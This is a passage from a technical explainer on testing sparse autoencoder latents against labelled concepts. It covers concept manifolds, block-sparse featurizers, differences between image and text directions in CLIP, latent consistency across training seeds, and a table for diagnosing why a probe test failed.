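Both codes describe the pose well, but the tests rank them differently. The one-latent probe does well on the broad latents because it can set a threshold on the activation, whereas matching counts every activation above zero.

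Identifying a patch by its position in the image can require two latents. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) trained SAEs on several vision transformers that divide an image into 14 × 14 patches. It found latents that respond mainly to one row or one column, whatever the image shows, although a few were less clean. If the concept is "the patch in row 1, column 5", a perfect row latent is active on 14 patches, only one of which is right, so its F1 is 0.13. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit would not add the column latent, because joining the two with OR lowers the F1 to 0.07. A two-latent probe could identify the patch without error by requiring both latents to be active.

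### Concept manifolds

The circle of poses is a simple manifold, a smooth curve or surface along which a concept varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, much as the broad latents do.
- **Shattering.** Different latents cover separate regions, as the narrow ones do.
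- **Dilution.** Many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

The first test used TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data that combined known circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes. The SAEs captured these manifolds best with about four active latents per input. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

They then trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and looked for manifolds such as years, colours and days of the week. The variance explained kept rising even after they had added many more latents than each manifold has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. In the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade. A one-latent test for "1987" would therefore do poorly, even though several latents together could identify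 the year.

Groups of latents that together represent a manifold are difficult to find because latents for neighbouring parts of the manifold need not have similar directions. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, cosine similarity between directions failed to group latents for colours, days and temperatures, but statistics on which latents fire together separated them well.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of several directions. Its block-sparse featurizers use a few blocks for each embedding. The size of a block's activity indicates whether a concept is present, and the individual values within the block indicate where the example lies on the concept's manifold. On artificial mixtures of manifolds, individual blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of the matching manifold, against a ceiling of 99%. A TopK SAE explained about 53%,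 but it was at a disadvantage because the data followed the block method's assumptions.

In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks described the embeddings more compactly than single directions did, and that concepts typically needed two to four dimensions. Some blocks represented lighting and shadows. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, they found that neurons known for detecting curves at different angles all read from one continuous manifold. A one-latent probe would score lower on such concepts because they have more than one dimension. A probe restricted to one block would be a fairer test, provided that the probes it is compared with could use as many numbers.

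*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,000 latents in an SAE trained on DINOv2, with about eight active per token. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. Many latents were more alike than random directions would be, and some formed opposite pairs, like the two ends of one scale. The latents therefore did not look like independent, nearly perpendicular directions. Three latents fired weakly on very many tokens and encoded position.

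The study also found "Elsewhere" latents, which fire around an object but not on it, and stop firing when the object is removed. An "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits could match the whole-image label "rabbit" perfectly, but its IoU under Network Dissection would be zero because it never overlaps the rabbit.

To explain these patterns, Fel and colleagues propose a working hypothesis, with preliminary evidence, that a token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture combines a few typical examples, such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours. A token would then express a concept by being near a particular point rather than far along a direction. A linear probe could therefore miss a concept whose region lies between others, as it missed the grey birds between black and white ones.

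### Different directions for images and text

CLIP is trained to place an image near its caption, but SAEs can find different directions for the same concept in its image and text embeddings. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from COCO. For each of 65 object categories, they chose the image latent and the text latent that best distinguished examples of the category. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61°.

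An SAE trained on both kinds of embedding can therefore reduce its reconstruction error by splitting a concept into an image latent and a text latent. Lee and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this split minimises the error when the SAE has enough latents. Forcing image and text embeddings to share a latent for the concept makes the reconstruction worse.

This matters for any test that uses words in place of labelled images. A probe trained on captions may use the wrong direction for photographs, and comparing a latent's direction with the text embedding of "umbrella" may understate how well the latent detects umbrellas. Random differences between training runs do not seem to explain the gap between image and text directions, because directions matched more closely when both SAEs were trained on images or both on text.

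### Different latents from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can learn different latents if their random seeds differ. Choi and colleagues measured this by training every SAE three times and pairing each latent with its closest match in another run. They compared the paired latents' directions by cosine similarity and their activations by correlation.

| Average over CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
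|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Six SAE designs (implied by the reported gains) | About 0.71 | About 0.57 |

The gains are 17.6% and 35.9% over the average SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% over the best design on each measure. For CLIP with 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average similarity above 0.7 to their counterparts in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 (roughly a third) for a ReLU SAE.

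Average test scores can hide this instability. At the same dictionary size, the standard deviation of the sparse-probing scores across seeds was at most 0.02 for every method, so SAEs trained with different seeds can reliably have a good latent for a class without having the same one. A claim about a particular latent therefore needs support from a second training run. In artificial data, methods with more consistent latents also recovered more of the true ones, but consistency does not prove that a latent is right, because two runs can produce the same wrong latent.

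An imperfect match between latents and a concept is sometimes harmless, because an SAE can divide a manifold in many equally valid ways, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. In the pose example, the twelve narrow latents would describe the circle just as well if they were all shifted by 15°, but the best three-latent match for "facing left" would fall from 1.00 to 0.83.

The result also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions yet never fire together, or perpendicular directions yet always fire together, even when the SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. For example, the three latents for split birds could all share one "bird" direction. They would then look like duplicates if compared by direction but unrelated if compared by when they fire.

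### Finding the cause of a failed test

Comparing probes at different stages helps to locate the problem.

| Linear probe on the embedding | Linear probe on the code | One or a few latents | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fail | The vision model, or a non-linear arrangement |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fail | The SAE lost the information |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail | The SAE's division of the concept, or the concept list |

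If a linear probe on the embedding fails, a non-linear classifier can test whether the embedding still encodes the concept. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there in a form that a linear probe cannot use. If it also fails, and the labels are reliable, the vision model has probably not encoded the concept, at least in the layer and tokens tested.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a possible example. A CLIP latent responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons, but in DINOv2 the same images activate separate latents for details such as crumpled metal. The paper concludes that DINOv2 lacks an abstract concept of an accident because it learned without text. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from SAE latents. If a linear probe could recognise accidents across styles from DINOv2's embeddings, that would suggest that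 DINOv2 does represent the concept and the SAE failed to capture it in one latent.

When only the few-latent tests fail, the next step is to check which latents fire on the missed examples. If a "bird" latent misses owls, the problem is in the SAE, because any sensible definition of "bird" includes owls. If separate latents accurately detect songbirds, water birds and birds of prey, the SAE's categories are just finer than those in the concept list. With pose, the problem may be in the concept list, because it sets a sharp boundary on a continuous property.

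A missing match between latents and labelled concepts is weaker evidence against an SAE when the list of concepts is incomplete or arbitrary. Reconstruction error cannot identify the right dictionary, so Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose using labelled concepts as a partial reference. In their proposal, small groups of latents should recover the concepts that researchers have good reason to expect, while the other latents can represent things nobody has labelled.
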